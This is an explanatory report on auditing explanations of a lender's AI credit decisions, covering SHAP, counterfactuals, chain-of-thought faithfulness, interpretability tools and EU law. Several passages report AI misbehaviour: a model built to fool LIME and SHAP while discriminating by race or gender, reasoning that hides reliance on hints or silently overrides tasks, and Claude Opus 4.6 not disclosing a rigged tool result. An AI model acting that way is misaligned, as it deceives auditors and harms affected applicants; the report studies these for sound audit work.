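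The lender's audit criterion for letters does not specify the reference applicants, and without them the factor that lowered the score most is undefined. The record for application 31847 should therefore include the reference applicants, or the identifying number of a fixed set that the lender keeps.

The grouping of features also needs to be held fixed. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) gives a lending example in which the importance assigned to age falls when the explanation uses age bands instead of exact ages, even though the model is the same. A vendor could use this to make age look harmless to an auditor.

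### Which change would have reversed the refusal

A loan applicant may care less about how much each input contributed to the score than about what would have got the loan approved. A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed such explanations to help people understand decisions, contest them and change future ones.

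If the refused applicant had the first reference applicant's income but kept their own debt, they would score 620. If they had the reference applicant's debt but kept their own income, they would score 660. With a pass mark of 600, either change alone would reverse the refusal, so "your income was too low" and "your debts were too high" are both true answers.

The applicant could not have learned this from the attribution. Restoring the income adds 60 points, to 620, whereas its share of −50 might suggest a rise of only 50, to 610. If the pass mark were 640, restoring the income would no longer be enough, although its share would still be −50.

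Software usually picks the counterfactual nearest to the applicant's actual record. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) lists common measures of a good counterfactual, including the size of the change, the number of features it alters, and whether the altered record resembles those of real people. To measure the size of a change, someone must decide how much extra monthly income is as hard to achieve as paying off €1,000 of debt. No formula can determine that amount, and it differs between a nurse who can take extra shifts and a pensioner who cannot.

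The nearest change may also be one that the person cannot make, so software must hold features such as age fixed. Less obviously, features affect one another, which *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) illustrates with income and savings. The lender's applicant might change jobs to earn more and then lose points for having just started a new job. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) cites the argument that counterfactuals give people a target without explaining how to reach it.

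*Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) describes an invented loan applicant who asks what led to the refusal and how to improve the chances next time. It helps to answer these questions separately. To explain the refusal, the lender should mention both debt and income, since leaving one out would suggest that the other was the only obstacle. An applicant whose debts are recorded incorrectly in the credit bureau's file needs to know that debt mattered, even if a rise in income would be the smaller change. To advise on the next application, the lender should start with a change this applicant can make and say how long the advice holds, because a new model version or cut-off could mean that someone pays off the debt and is still refused.

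### Experiments on reliability

Early experiments gave reasons to distrust attributions, and later work has shown more precisely where the trouble lies.

In 2022, Krishna and colleagues applied six explanation methods to the same models on four benchmarks and found that the methods disagreed, which they called the disagreement problem. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that the median correlation between the methods' rankings of features was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. It argues that most such disagreement is unsurprising, because the methods calculate different quantities. Disagreement is evidence of a fault only when two methods use the same output, features and reference.

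Explanations can also differ between models that make the same decisions. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, used the same explanation method to compare models that gave identical yes-or-no predictions. In 35.4 per cent of 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets, the correlation between the two models' SHAP rankings was below 0.5. Rankings mostly agreed between models of the same type, but often differed between tree-based and linear models. Both explanations can be correct, because two models can reach the same decision in different ways. But if the lender replaces its model with a different type, the reasons in its letters may change even where the refusals stay the same, and an audit that compared only the decisions would miss this.

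Even one method applied to one model can vary from run to run. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran SHAP five times for each person, each time with a new sample of 100 other people's records to fill in missing features. They held the trained model fixed. With one type of neural network, the results depended strongly on the dataset:

| Dataset | Records | How often the usual leading feature came first |
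|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | About 96 to 97% of runs |
| Diabetes | 392 | About 96 to 97% of runs |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 70.2% of runs |

On the last dataset, the leading feature differed between runs in 42.9 per cent of comparisons. The usual measure of distance between explanations barely reflected these differences, because small changes in importance scores were enough to swap features of similar importance. Explanations of confident predictions were not reliably more stable.

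The lender can remove this variation by using the same saved reference applicants every time and, if there are few enough features, calculating the values exactly. Sudjianto and Burakov calculated them exactly by grouping related fields into six blocks, which requires only 64 scores for each reference applicant. But stable values may still be poor. When Hwang and colleagues replaced the random samples with a few cluster averages, repeated runs agreed much more closely, yet on the Give Me Some Credit dataset the three leading features often differed from those calculated with the full training data.

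### Models built to mislead the explanation

The results so far concern honest models. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, which appeared at a conference in early 2020, showed that someone could also build a model to deceive both tools. LIME and SHAP learn about a model by giving it altered records, and many of these look unlike any real person's. The researchers trained a detector to recognise them. Their model then behaved in two ways:

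- For a real record, it decided purely by race or gender.
- For an altered record, it decided by a harmless feature.

They tried this on 6,172 defendants from the COMPAS data, 1,994 US communities and about 1,000 German loan applicants. They report that the standard versions of the tools did not flag race or gender as important for any of the test cases.

Two papers tested new defences against this attack. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) tested an explanation method on deceptive models for credit scoring and criminal justice and found that the attack did not mislead it. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) describes AXE, a measure for judging explanations that always scored the correct explanation above the false ones. Both defences are useful, but they were tested against an attack that was already public, and someone who knows the defences may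 design a different attack.

An auditor who knows the applicants' gender has a simpler way to guard against this trick, which is to compare refusal rates by gender in the decision log. The deceptive model still discriminates against real applicants, so the comparison would expose a model that decides by gender alone, whatever the SHAP values are. Subtler bias would be harder to find this way. An auditor with access to the model's files can also look for the detector.

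### Checks that an auditor can run

The following checks all need a test copy of the scoring model. The first is to alter the features that an explanation names and see whether the score changes. For a sample of March refusals, the auditor could replace each applicant's debts with the reference value and record the new scores. If a refusal letter lists debts as a reason but the score does not change, something is probably wrong.

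It is only probably wrong, because two reasonable versions of this test can give opposite verdicts. Suppose a reference applicant scores 700. Missed payments lower the score by 100, and so does a court order for debt, but having both costs no more than having one. Low income lowers it by 40. An applicant with all three scores 560. One explanation names missed payments as the main reason, and another names income:

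| Test | Missed payments | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the named feature, and set the rest to the reference | 600, close to the actual 560 | 660, far from 560 |
| Set only the named feature to the reference | Still 560 | Rises to 600 |

Missed payments score better on the first test, and income scores better on the second. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that three established tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. It concludes that whoever picks a test must justify the choice by the explanation's purpose. For a letter about what counted against the applicant, the first test seems better, since the missed payments would have been damaging on their own. For advice on what to change, the second is better, because clearing up the missed payments alone would achieve nothing.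 The auditor should choose the test before seeing the results.

Altered records also have to be consistent, so related fields should change together. If the auditor changes a credit card balance but not the share of the limit in use, the record contradicts itself, and the model's output for it means little.

The auditor can also run the explanation software on a model whose workings the auditor already knows. The points table would do, because its correct attributions follow from subtraction. The auditor can also write a model that uses only debts and check whether the software gives every other feature a share of zero. Passing these tests shows that the software calculates correctly on simple models, but not necessarily on the lender's model, which may combine features in ways the test models did not.

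The easiest check is to explain each sampled refusal five or ten times, with fresh reference samples each time, and count how often the leading reason changes. Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting this variation instead of treating a single run as the explanation. If debts and income have shares of −52 and −49, and each varies by 5 from run to run, the lender has no basis for ranking them. The criterion should then allow a letter that names both.

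### What an attribution leaves open

An attribution describes how a model calculates a score, not what causes people to default. In Sudjianto and Burakov's extreme case, the applicant's credit history of more than 24 years counted as a risk when compared with the random group. The researchers had deliberately written a risk formula in which a short history lowered the risk of people who used much of their credit. The attribution correctly reflected that pattern, but it is not evidence that a long credit history makes anyone less likely to repay.

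Correlated features can also cause confusion. Rudin points out that age and criminal history are correlated with race in data on reoffending. Someone could therefore approximate a model that never uses race with a formula that does, and wrongly conclude that the model decides by race. The opposite mistake is also possible. If an attribution gives most of the weight to an applicant's postal district, a reader could overlook that the district stands in for ethnic origin.

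An attribution also does not show whether the refusal was justified, because the shares add up to the score whether the score is right or wrong. Suppose the bureau has confused two people with the same name and recorded a debt of €11,200 for an applicant who owes €1,200. The software would still report, correctly, that debt lowered the score most. Someone has to compare the bureau's file with the applicant's own papers to find the error. Even if the file is right, the lender needs evidence from past loans that people with such scores often fail to repay, and a reason for its choice of pass mark.

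## Explaining the output of a language model

Shapley values can explain why applicant 31847 scored 0.78, but not why the letter cited a short employment history, because they explain numerical outputs and the letter is text. The auditor first has to specify what needs explaining, which here is why the letter cited employment history rather than debts.

Evidence about that choice can come from the model's own account of its reasons, the documents it received, the texts the provider trained it on, and its internal activity. The lender can collect the first two itself, but it needs the provider's help with the others unless the model's weights and training data are public.

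### The reasoning before the answer

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a chain of thought. For this letter, it might have read: "The policy passage is about time in the current job. The applicant has 14 months. I will give that as the reason." If the text accurately reflects how the model produced the letter, the auditor has an explanation. However, the lender's record has no field for the chain of thought, and some suppliers return only a summary of it.

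Researchers test the faithfulness of a model's written reasoning by planting hints in questions. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned relying on it. On average across six kinds of hint, it did so in 25 per cent of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek R1. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so an auditor should not take length and detail as evidence that reasoning is faithful.

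A larger test followed in March 2026. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, collected 10,506 cases in which 12 reasoning models with public weights had followed a misleading hint, and searched their texts for words related to it:

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| In the answer, with or without the reasoning | 32.8% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

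A reader would have found a trace of the hint in a third of the cases by reading only the answers, and in 88 per cent by also reading the reasoning. The share of cases with the hint only in the reasoning ranged from 19.6 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7 per cent for Step-3.5-Flash.

These figures look much better than those of 2025, but they come from an easier test. Young counted keywords, so a model that mentions the professor and then claims to have worked out the answer independently still counts as faithful. The rate also depends on the kind of hint and, according to *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), on where and how the hint is given. A lender therefore can't apply a faithfulness rate from a published test to its own letters.

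The evaluation group METR defended written reasoning in August 2025, pointing out that most planted hints are so simple that a model can use them without writing anything down. When METR made the hints too complex for that, the models almost always wrote out how they used them. This is a good argument for reading the reasoning behind a long calculation or a planned cyberattack. It helps less with a refusal letter, because picking one reason from a short record is easy enough that a model may not need to write out how it did so. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a December report from the UK AI Security Institute, found that visible reasoning is becoming less dependable as evidence of what frontier models are doing.

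Reasoning can also mislead in ways other than leaving out a hint. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes tests in which models had to stay faithful to source documents and sometimes overrode that task. GPT-4o's reasoning typically discussed the structure of the document and never mentioned the override. Claude's reasoning looked responsible, but the model had replaced the assigned task with a safety evaluation. A reader who had not seen the original instruction could not have noticed the change. The auditor therefore needs to read the reasoning alongside the lender's standing instructions.

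*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that developers publish the results of several kinds of test. The lender could run small versions of them, if its supplier allows edits to the reasoning:

| Test | At the lender | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Plant a cue | Add a note that the branch manager suspects the applicant's job history | More letters blame employment, and the reasoning does not mention the note |
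| Change or remove a step | Replace "14 months" in the reasoning with "14 years" | The letter stays the same, so that step probably did no work |
| Paraphrase | Reword the reasoning without changing its meaning | The letter changes, so the exact wording may carry hidden information |

According to the same paper, no leading developer reported a full set of such tests as of November 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI report some, but they use different methods.

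If a cue does have a hidden effect, the auditor may want to know where in the reasoning it enters. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes restarting the model many times from each of several sentences in its reasoning and comparing the answers. A sharp shift in the answers after one sentence suggests that the effect enters there, while a gradual shift suggests a slight bias that builds up.

### Reasons given afterwards

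The model has no memory of 12 March. If the auditor asked it in June why it cited employment, it would infer a likely reason from the letter and the record, as any other reader would.

A model may be wrong about how it produced an answer, even one it has just given. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path inside the model estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

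*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a related experiment. The researchers inserted made-up reasons into a model's reasoning, for instance that it should avoid naming Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. They then checked whether the model would report the influence, and, as the title indicates, it did not.

An after-the-fact reason is still useful as a hypothesis, because its predictions can be tested. Suppose the model answers that 14 months in a job is too short. Then letters for the same applicant with 14 years in the job should no longer cite employment as a problem. If 43 of 50 replays still do, the stated reason is wrong. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) judges explanations by experiments of this kind, which need no planted hint. It also cites a simpler check for contradictions. If a model answers yes to both "Is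 X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?", at least one of its two lines of reasoning must be wrong.

### Citations and the passages behind them

The letter to applicant 31847 cites section 6.1 of the lending policy. Suppose that under this section, staff should prefer applicants with two years in their job, but the letter states that the lender requires two years. The cited passage exists but does not support the statement in the letter. A person can find this error by reading the passage and the letter side by side.

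Such errors were common in earlier systems. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had people check the answers of four AI search services. About 74.5 per cent of the citations supported the sentence they accompanied, and only 51.5 per cent of the sentences had full support. In a 2025 study of medical answers, Wu and colleagues found that around 30 per cent of the statements by GPT-4o with web search lacked support from its sources. Both studies used models that are now old, and rates vary with the task, so the lender should measure the error rate in its own letters, using the sample it already has.

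A cited passage may support an answer without having influenced it. A model can write a sentence from what it learned in training and then cite a passage that agrees with it. *Correctness Is Not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat et al., 2024) estimated that up to 57 per cent of citations in its tests lacked faithfulness in this sense. To detect this, the auditor has to remove the passage and see whether the answer changes, because reading alone cannot reveal it.

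Replays have already shown that adding the missing passage on debts nearly always corrected the letter. The auditor now tests the passage that was there, again with 50 drafts for each condition and invented results:

| What the model received | Letters that blame employment |
|---|---|
| The employment passage, as on 12 March | 44 of 50 |
| No passage at all | 15 of 50 |
| A passage on branch opening hours instead | 24 of 50 |

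The last two rows differ because removal leaves the model with no policy text at all. That situation may never occur in service, and many of the letters may become vague and give no reason. Mahale rejects removal as a test of agents' steps on these grounds. Replacement is the fairer comparison, although the auditor should try several neutral passages in case the text about opening hours has an effect of its own.

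According to these figures, the employment passage made the wrong reason more likely, but 24 letters gave employment as the reason even without the passage. The applicant's data still included "14 months in current job", and the model could have used that instead. As in the earlier replays, changing one thing at a time can also hide a cause, such as when two passages contain the same rule.

ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al., 2024) assesses several passages at once. It removes many random combinations of them, records how the probability of the original sentence changes, and fits a simple formula that gives each passage a weight. LIME works similarly, but with features instead of passages. ContextCite is less reliable when passages matter only in combination, and it requires token probabilities, which many suppliers do not return.

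### Training data: a match and a cause

When the model received no useful passage, its tendency to give employment as a reason may come from the many bank letters and advice pages in its training data.

OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, looks for such sources. It takes a model's answer, finds word sequences that occur verbatim in the training data, keeps the long and unusual ones, and shows the documents that contain them. A search takes seconds. The tool works on the institute's own OLMo models because their training data, which run to trillions of tokens, are public. The lender's provider does not publish its data, so the lender could use OLMoTrace only if it switched to one of these models.

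Suppose OLMoTrace found the phrase "your current employment is of short duration" in an old letter from a Scottish bank. The match would prove that the document was in the training data, which is useful if the question is whether the model copied something. It would not prove that the document caused the model to write the sentence. Many other letters might have taught the model the same phrase, in which case leaving out the Scottish one would have changed nothing. The model could also have copied the words from the lender's instructions. And a document that shares no phrase with the model's letter, such as a guide that advises banks to mention employment first, could have had more effect than any letter in the training data. OLMoTrace's developers warn against reading the documents it finds as causes.

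A causal claim means that the model would have written something else if it had never seen the document. The direct test is to train it again without the document, which costs far too much for a large model. Influence functions estimate the result instead:

influence of document z ≈ g(letter)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here g(z) lists how each of the model's weights would have to change to make document z more probable, g(letter) does the same for the letter, and H corrects for interactions between the weights. If a model had only two weights and we ignored H, a letter with the list (3, 1) and a document with the list (2, 0) would give an influence of 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 6. A second document with the list (−1, 3) would have an influence of 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0, even if it shared a whole sentence with the letter.

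Grosse and colleagues applied the method to models with up to 52 billion weights in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) and found that typical outputs did not trace back to a handful of documents. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang and colleagues found that an ordinary word search was better at finding documents that state a given fact, while their influence method was better at finding documents that raised the model's probability of stating it. For large models, the influence figures are approximations that researchers can check only indirectly, for example by training the model a little more on one document and measuring the change.

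The training data also cannot explain why the model cited employment in 44 replays of the letter of 12 March but in only a few once the debt passage was present, because the model had the same training data in both cases. The data may explain why the model cites employment when the input offers no better reason, but that is a question for the provider.

A provider can sometimes explain why a model produced a particular output. Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally replied in Russian or another language to prompts written in English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, report that the model's internal activity contained references to the other language well before the model used it. This led them to search for training examples that paired a translated prompt with an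 untranslated reply, and they found some. The discovery strongly supports their explanation that such examples caused the replies, although only training without those examples would have tested it directly.

### Tracing a circuit

While a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers use circuit tracing to try to find which parts of this activity led to an output. In Anthropic's version, they break the activations into features, which are patterns that respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 91. An attribution graph then shows the estimated effect of each feature on later features and on the answer. To check the graph, researchers can suppress a feature and see whether the answer changes as predicted.

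Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used such a graph in a case that resembles the lender's letter. A user gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and asked it to use a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning that the tool had returned a different answer. Its instructions described the tool's output as hidden from the user but also required it to report results accurately.

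The trace showed that features for "ends in 91" were already active while the model read the question, so it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. Anyone who read only the reply would assume that 491 came from the tool. Both the earlier answer and the tool's result influenced the reply, the earlier answer more strongly. The researchers also found signs of deception in the model's activity, but only where it wrote the number. They concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and had probably not planned to deceive.

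The lender's model also received a result, the score record with debts at the top, but gave employment instead. A trace might show whether the policy passage had already led the model to employment, so that the score record then had too little effect. The lender cannot run a trace on a rented model. Even the provider might learn little from one, since Lindsey and colleagues reported in 2025 that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

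### Turning activations into text

Attribution graphs take experts a long time to read. In the rigged-tool case, the first clue came from a quicker tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026. An NLA consists of two language models. The verbalizer receives an activation and describes it in words, and the reconstructor estimates the activation from those words alone. Training rewards the pair when the estimate is close to the original.

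The quality score is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 if it reconstructs activations perfectly. The researchers' NLAs scored 0.6 to 0.8. The researchers also edited the texts to test whether they describe something that affects the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", and the NLA text for the end of the first line mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed rabbits to mice in the text, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activity. The couplet then often ended in "mouse" or "house", but the method worked only about half of the time.

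The texts also contain made-up details, such as a chronicle named in the text for a passage on Korean historical records that did not mention it. The researchers found general themes more reliable than names or quotations, and trusted a claim more if it recurred at several points in the text. They could check only claims about what the model had read. Nobody has an independent record of what a model believed or intended, so a claim like "the model wants to hide the debts" is much harder to test.

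Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training goal itself is the problem, because a description can identify an activation without being true of it. In the description "the model wants to hide the applicant's debts from the reader", the words "applicant" and "debts" might be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation, and "wants to hide" could be made up without lowering the score. Deleting claims one by one offers some protection. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that true claims mattered more to the reconstruction than false ones on average, but the pattern was too noisy to verify any single claim.

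More training does not solve this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as their NLAs improved. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that unsupported details increased under the usual training method. Chen proposes a different method, Flow-NLA, that curbs the increase on three model families.

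It is also unclear how much such tools add to what an auditor can learn from the transcript. *Would this change your answer?* compared explanations based on the transcript alone with explanations that also used interpretability tools. The tools did not improve explanations for Qwen3-8B, a small model, whether or not it wrote out its reasoning. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that automated auditors with an NLA were better at finding out why a deliberately misaligned model misbehaved. The tools may be more useful when the transcript leaves out important information, as it did in the rigged-tool case.

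Developers' priorities reflect this mixed record. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering of models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic. Lindsey reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on such tools but does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

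### Whether a second analyst would agree

An audit finding should not depend on who did the analysis. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (August 2026), Mahale tested this for circuits, which are the subsets of a model's internal connections that supposedly produce a particular behaviour. The test used GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 with 32,491 such connections, and one well-studied task, in which the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

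To find a circuit, an analyst has to make several choices, such as how to switch off a connection and how to measure the effect. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of options, all taken from published software. Mahale then used fixed rules to turn each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU AI Act, for example that the behaviour arises in the early layers and involves many components.

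The flip rate is the share of pairs of analyses that lead to different statements. If five analyses out of ten point to early layers, three to late layers and two to the middle, there are 45 pairs. Of these, 10 + 3 + 1 = 14 agree and 31 do not, so the flip rate is 69 per cent. Mahale's results were:

| Conditions | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| All choices vary | 73.2% |
| Every analyst uses the same measure of damage | 59.4% |
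| Circuits of equal size, and statements that mention only the layers | 27.1% |

The most common statement, made in 41.1 per cent of the analyses, was that the behaviour is located in the early layers. The second most common, in 28.5 per cent, was that it is in the late layers.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) argues that different circuits can carry out the same computation. One objection, then, is that the analysts might only be describing one mechanism in different ways. Mahale checked whether the circuits got the same examples right. They agreed on 60 per cent of examples, hardly more than chance would produce (Cohen's kappa of 0.015), which answers the objection for this set of circuits.

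The 73.2 per cent figure still overstates the problem, because much of it comes from circuits of very different sizes. The 27.1 per cent figure is the better guide to how often analysts would disagree about where a behaviour arises. With size held fixed, the circuits were also more consistent than random ones, so they carry information. More than half of the combinations (52.3 per cent) produced no circuit. Nobody knows whether the result holds for modern models, which are many thousands of times larger.

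Mahale's proposed remedy would also suit other kinds of explanation. Before filing a claim, an analyst lists all the analysis choices a competent person could defend, runs the resulting analyses, and reports how many lead to the same claim. Mahale would accept a claim only if at least 80 per cent agree, or more under a stricter standard. For the letter, the auditor could combine five neutral passages with two ways of deciding whether a letter "blames" employment. If nine of these ten analyses point to the missing debt passage, the finding does not depend on one arbitrary choice. It could still be wrong because, as Mahale notes, even perfectly stable evidence can track the wrong thing.

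### What the auditor can write about one letter

For application 31847, the finding might read:

On 12 March the policy search returned one passage on length of employment and none on debts. The letter gave short employment as the reason, but the score record lists debts as the factor that lowered the score most, compared with the lender's saved reference applicants. When the recorded case was replayed 50 times, 44 letters gave short employment as the reason. When the policy passage on debts was added, only 4 of 50 letters did. The missing passage therefore probably caused the letter to give the wrong reason. This conclusion assumes that the provider still runs the version of the language model that was in use on 12 March. The audit did not establish how the model chose between the two reasons.

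"Probable" rests on the replays, which compare the same case with and without the passage. The other kinds of evidence support weaker wording:

| Evidence | Too strong | Defensible |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | "The model chose employment because 14 months was too short" | "The model's reasoning gave 14 months in the job as the ground" |
| Citation | "The model based the letter on section 6.1" | "The letter cites section 6.1, which does not contain the stated requirement" |
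| Training data | "The model learned this reason from a bank's letter" | "The same phrase occurs in a document in the training data" |
| Activation turned into text | "The model knew that debts were the real reason" | "A tool's description of the activity mentioned debts at several points; replays have not yet tested whether this affected the letter" |

The finding should also name the unapproved change to the search wording and the officer's six-second check as causes outside the language model. The lender can correct both without knowing more about what happened inside the model.

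## What users and affected people are told

The auditor's finding on application 31847 describes a policy search, a score record and 50 replays. The lender can use these to repair its system, but they are of little help to the applicant who disputed the refusal in June. The applicant needs to know why the lender refused the loan, which facts it relied on, and what to do if one of them is wrong.

### Four readers of one refusal

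| Reader | Needs to know | Can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officer | Which factors lowered the score, and whether the draft letter names them | Correct the letter, ask for a document or overturn the refusal |
| Applicant | That a model was involved, the main reasons, the facts used and how to object | Correct a fact, add a missing one, appeal or complain |
| Auditor | The full record, the model versions and reference applicants, and the same for many other cases | Test whether the explanations are true, and report faults that affect many people |
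| Regulator | The auditor's evidence, the lender's rules and its history of complaints | Demand more records, order changes or impose a penalty |

The officer needs an explanation that can be read in seconds, before the letter goes out. The applicant has more time to read it and is often the only one of these readers who knows whether the facts are right. Only the auditor and the regulator can compare one refusal with thousands of others.

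Austrian guidance on explanations also has separate versions for businesses and consumers. The Ministry of Social Affairs' *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) has a section on how to respond to a request for an explanation. The companion *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) has a glossary and an information sheet instead.

### Two explanations of application 31847

On 12 March, a more useful screen would have shown the officer this beside the draft:

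> The application scored 0.78, below the cut-off of 0.82. Compared with our reference applicants, debts of €11,200 lowered the score most, followed by two missed payments. The draft letter gives time in current job as the reason for the refusal, but this had almost no effect on the score. The policy search found no passage on debts. You can correct the letter, ask for documents or overturn the refusal.

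After the complaint in June, the lender could write to the applicant:

> In March we refused your application for a loan of €15,000. A computer model used your application and your credit bureau file to estimate how likely you were to repay, and the estimate was below the level we require. A loan officer approved the refusal without checking the details of the estimate. The main reason was your debts, which the bureau listed as €11,200 on 11 March. Two missed payments also counted against you. In our first letter, we wrongly gave your time in your current job as the reason, and we apologise. With debts of €7,000 and no other change, your estimate would have reached the required level, but we cannot promise that this will be true of a future application. You can reply to this letter if any of these facts are wrong or if we should know something else. A different officer will then look at your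 case.

The officer's screen leaves out information the model never received, such as the applicant's repayment of a debt the week before. It also leaves out the €7,000 figure, because the officer has to decide on this application, not advise on the next one. The applicant's letter leaves out the score, the model versions and the failed policy search, because the applicant could not check or change any of them.

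Neither version can confirm a suspicion of discrimination, however accurate it is.

### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the EU's consolidated text as of July 2026, gives a person affected by a decision the right to an explanation when three conditions hold. A deployer must have based the decision on output from a high-risk system of a listed kind, such as credit scoring. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree. The person must also consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

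The deployer then owes "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. In the letter above, the lender explains the system's role by mentioning the model and admitting that the officer did not check its estimate. If the lender had written that "an officer reviewed your application", it would have misdescribed that role.

The article sets no deadline or format. It also does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it can still cover a refusal that an officer has seriously considered.

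Mahale notes two limits of the duty. It falls on the deployer, although the provider may know far more about how the system works, and neither of the two required elements covers how the system produced its output. The lender could describe the model's role and the reasons for the refusal without any of the replays or circuit analysis an auditor might use.

*Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues for a broader reading of this right. BEUC wants explanations to help people recognise breaches of the Act, including poor human oversight and biased data, so that they can complain to the authorities. It also wants companies to explain significant decisions without being asked, and to give reasons when they refuse.

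The first part of this is practical for oversight, since the lender can say what its officer did, but much less so for bias, which a letter about a single case cannot reveal. The proposal for automatic explanations goes beyond the wording of Article 86, which gives a right "to obtain" an explanation. But it suits the lender's situation, because an applicant who receives a plausible but false reason has no cause to ask for another.

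### A right without the records to support it

Mahale points out that Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the AI Act's logging and documentation duties for such systems do not start until 2 December 2027. For those 16 months, people can request explanations, but the Act does not require anyone to keep the records needed to produce them.

The amended Act supports Mahale's dates. The European Union postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the logging duties, but not Chapter IX, which contains Article 86. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex confirms 2 August 2026 as the general date of application.

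The postponement also makes it less certain that anyone can use the right yet, because one of the postponed sections contains the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A lender could argue that no credit-scoring system counts as high-risk until those rules apply. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list of high-risk uses in the Act's annex, and that lawmakers would have postponed the article too if they had not meant it to apply yet.

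The other is Article 111(2), which exempts systems already in service when the postponed rules start to apply. It exempts them from "this Regulation", which, read literally, includes Article 86. Every system in use today went into service before December 2027, so on this reading the right would apply to almost no systems for now. But according to the regulation's preamble, the exemption is meant to give providers more time and spare them new requirements and certification, which has little to do with a deployer's duty to explain a decision.

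Mahale is therefore right about the timing, but "in force" may overstate what an applicant can enforce now. The lender should still prepare to answer requests, partly because EU data protection law already gives some applicants a similar right.

### The Court of Justice on a refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the judgment, which is available on the legal database BAILII, Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good, but the assessment behind the refusal had rated her as not creditworthy.

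An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought that CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also thought the company should list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case, C-203/22, that the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. The company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", in concise and intelligible language. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's press summary, repeats its suggestion that it may be appropriate to tell people how far different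 data would have changed the result. The €7,000 figure in the lender's letter provides this information.

The words "actually applied" matter most to an auditor, because a general description of how the lender scores applicants would not explain a particular refusal if the system had worked differently that day. A lender without records may therefore be unable to give the explanation the GDPR already requires. The court added that complexity does not release a company from its duty to explain.

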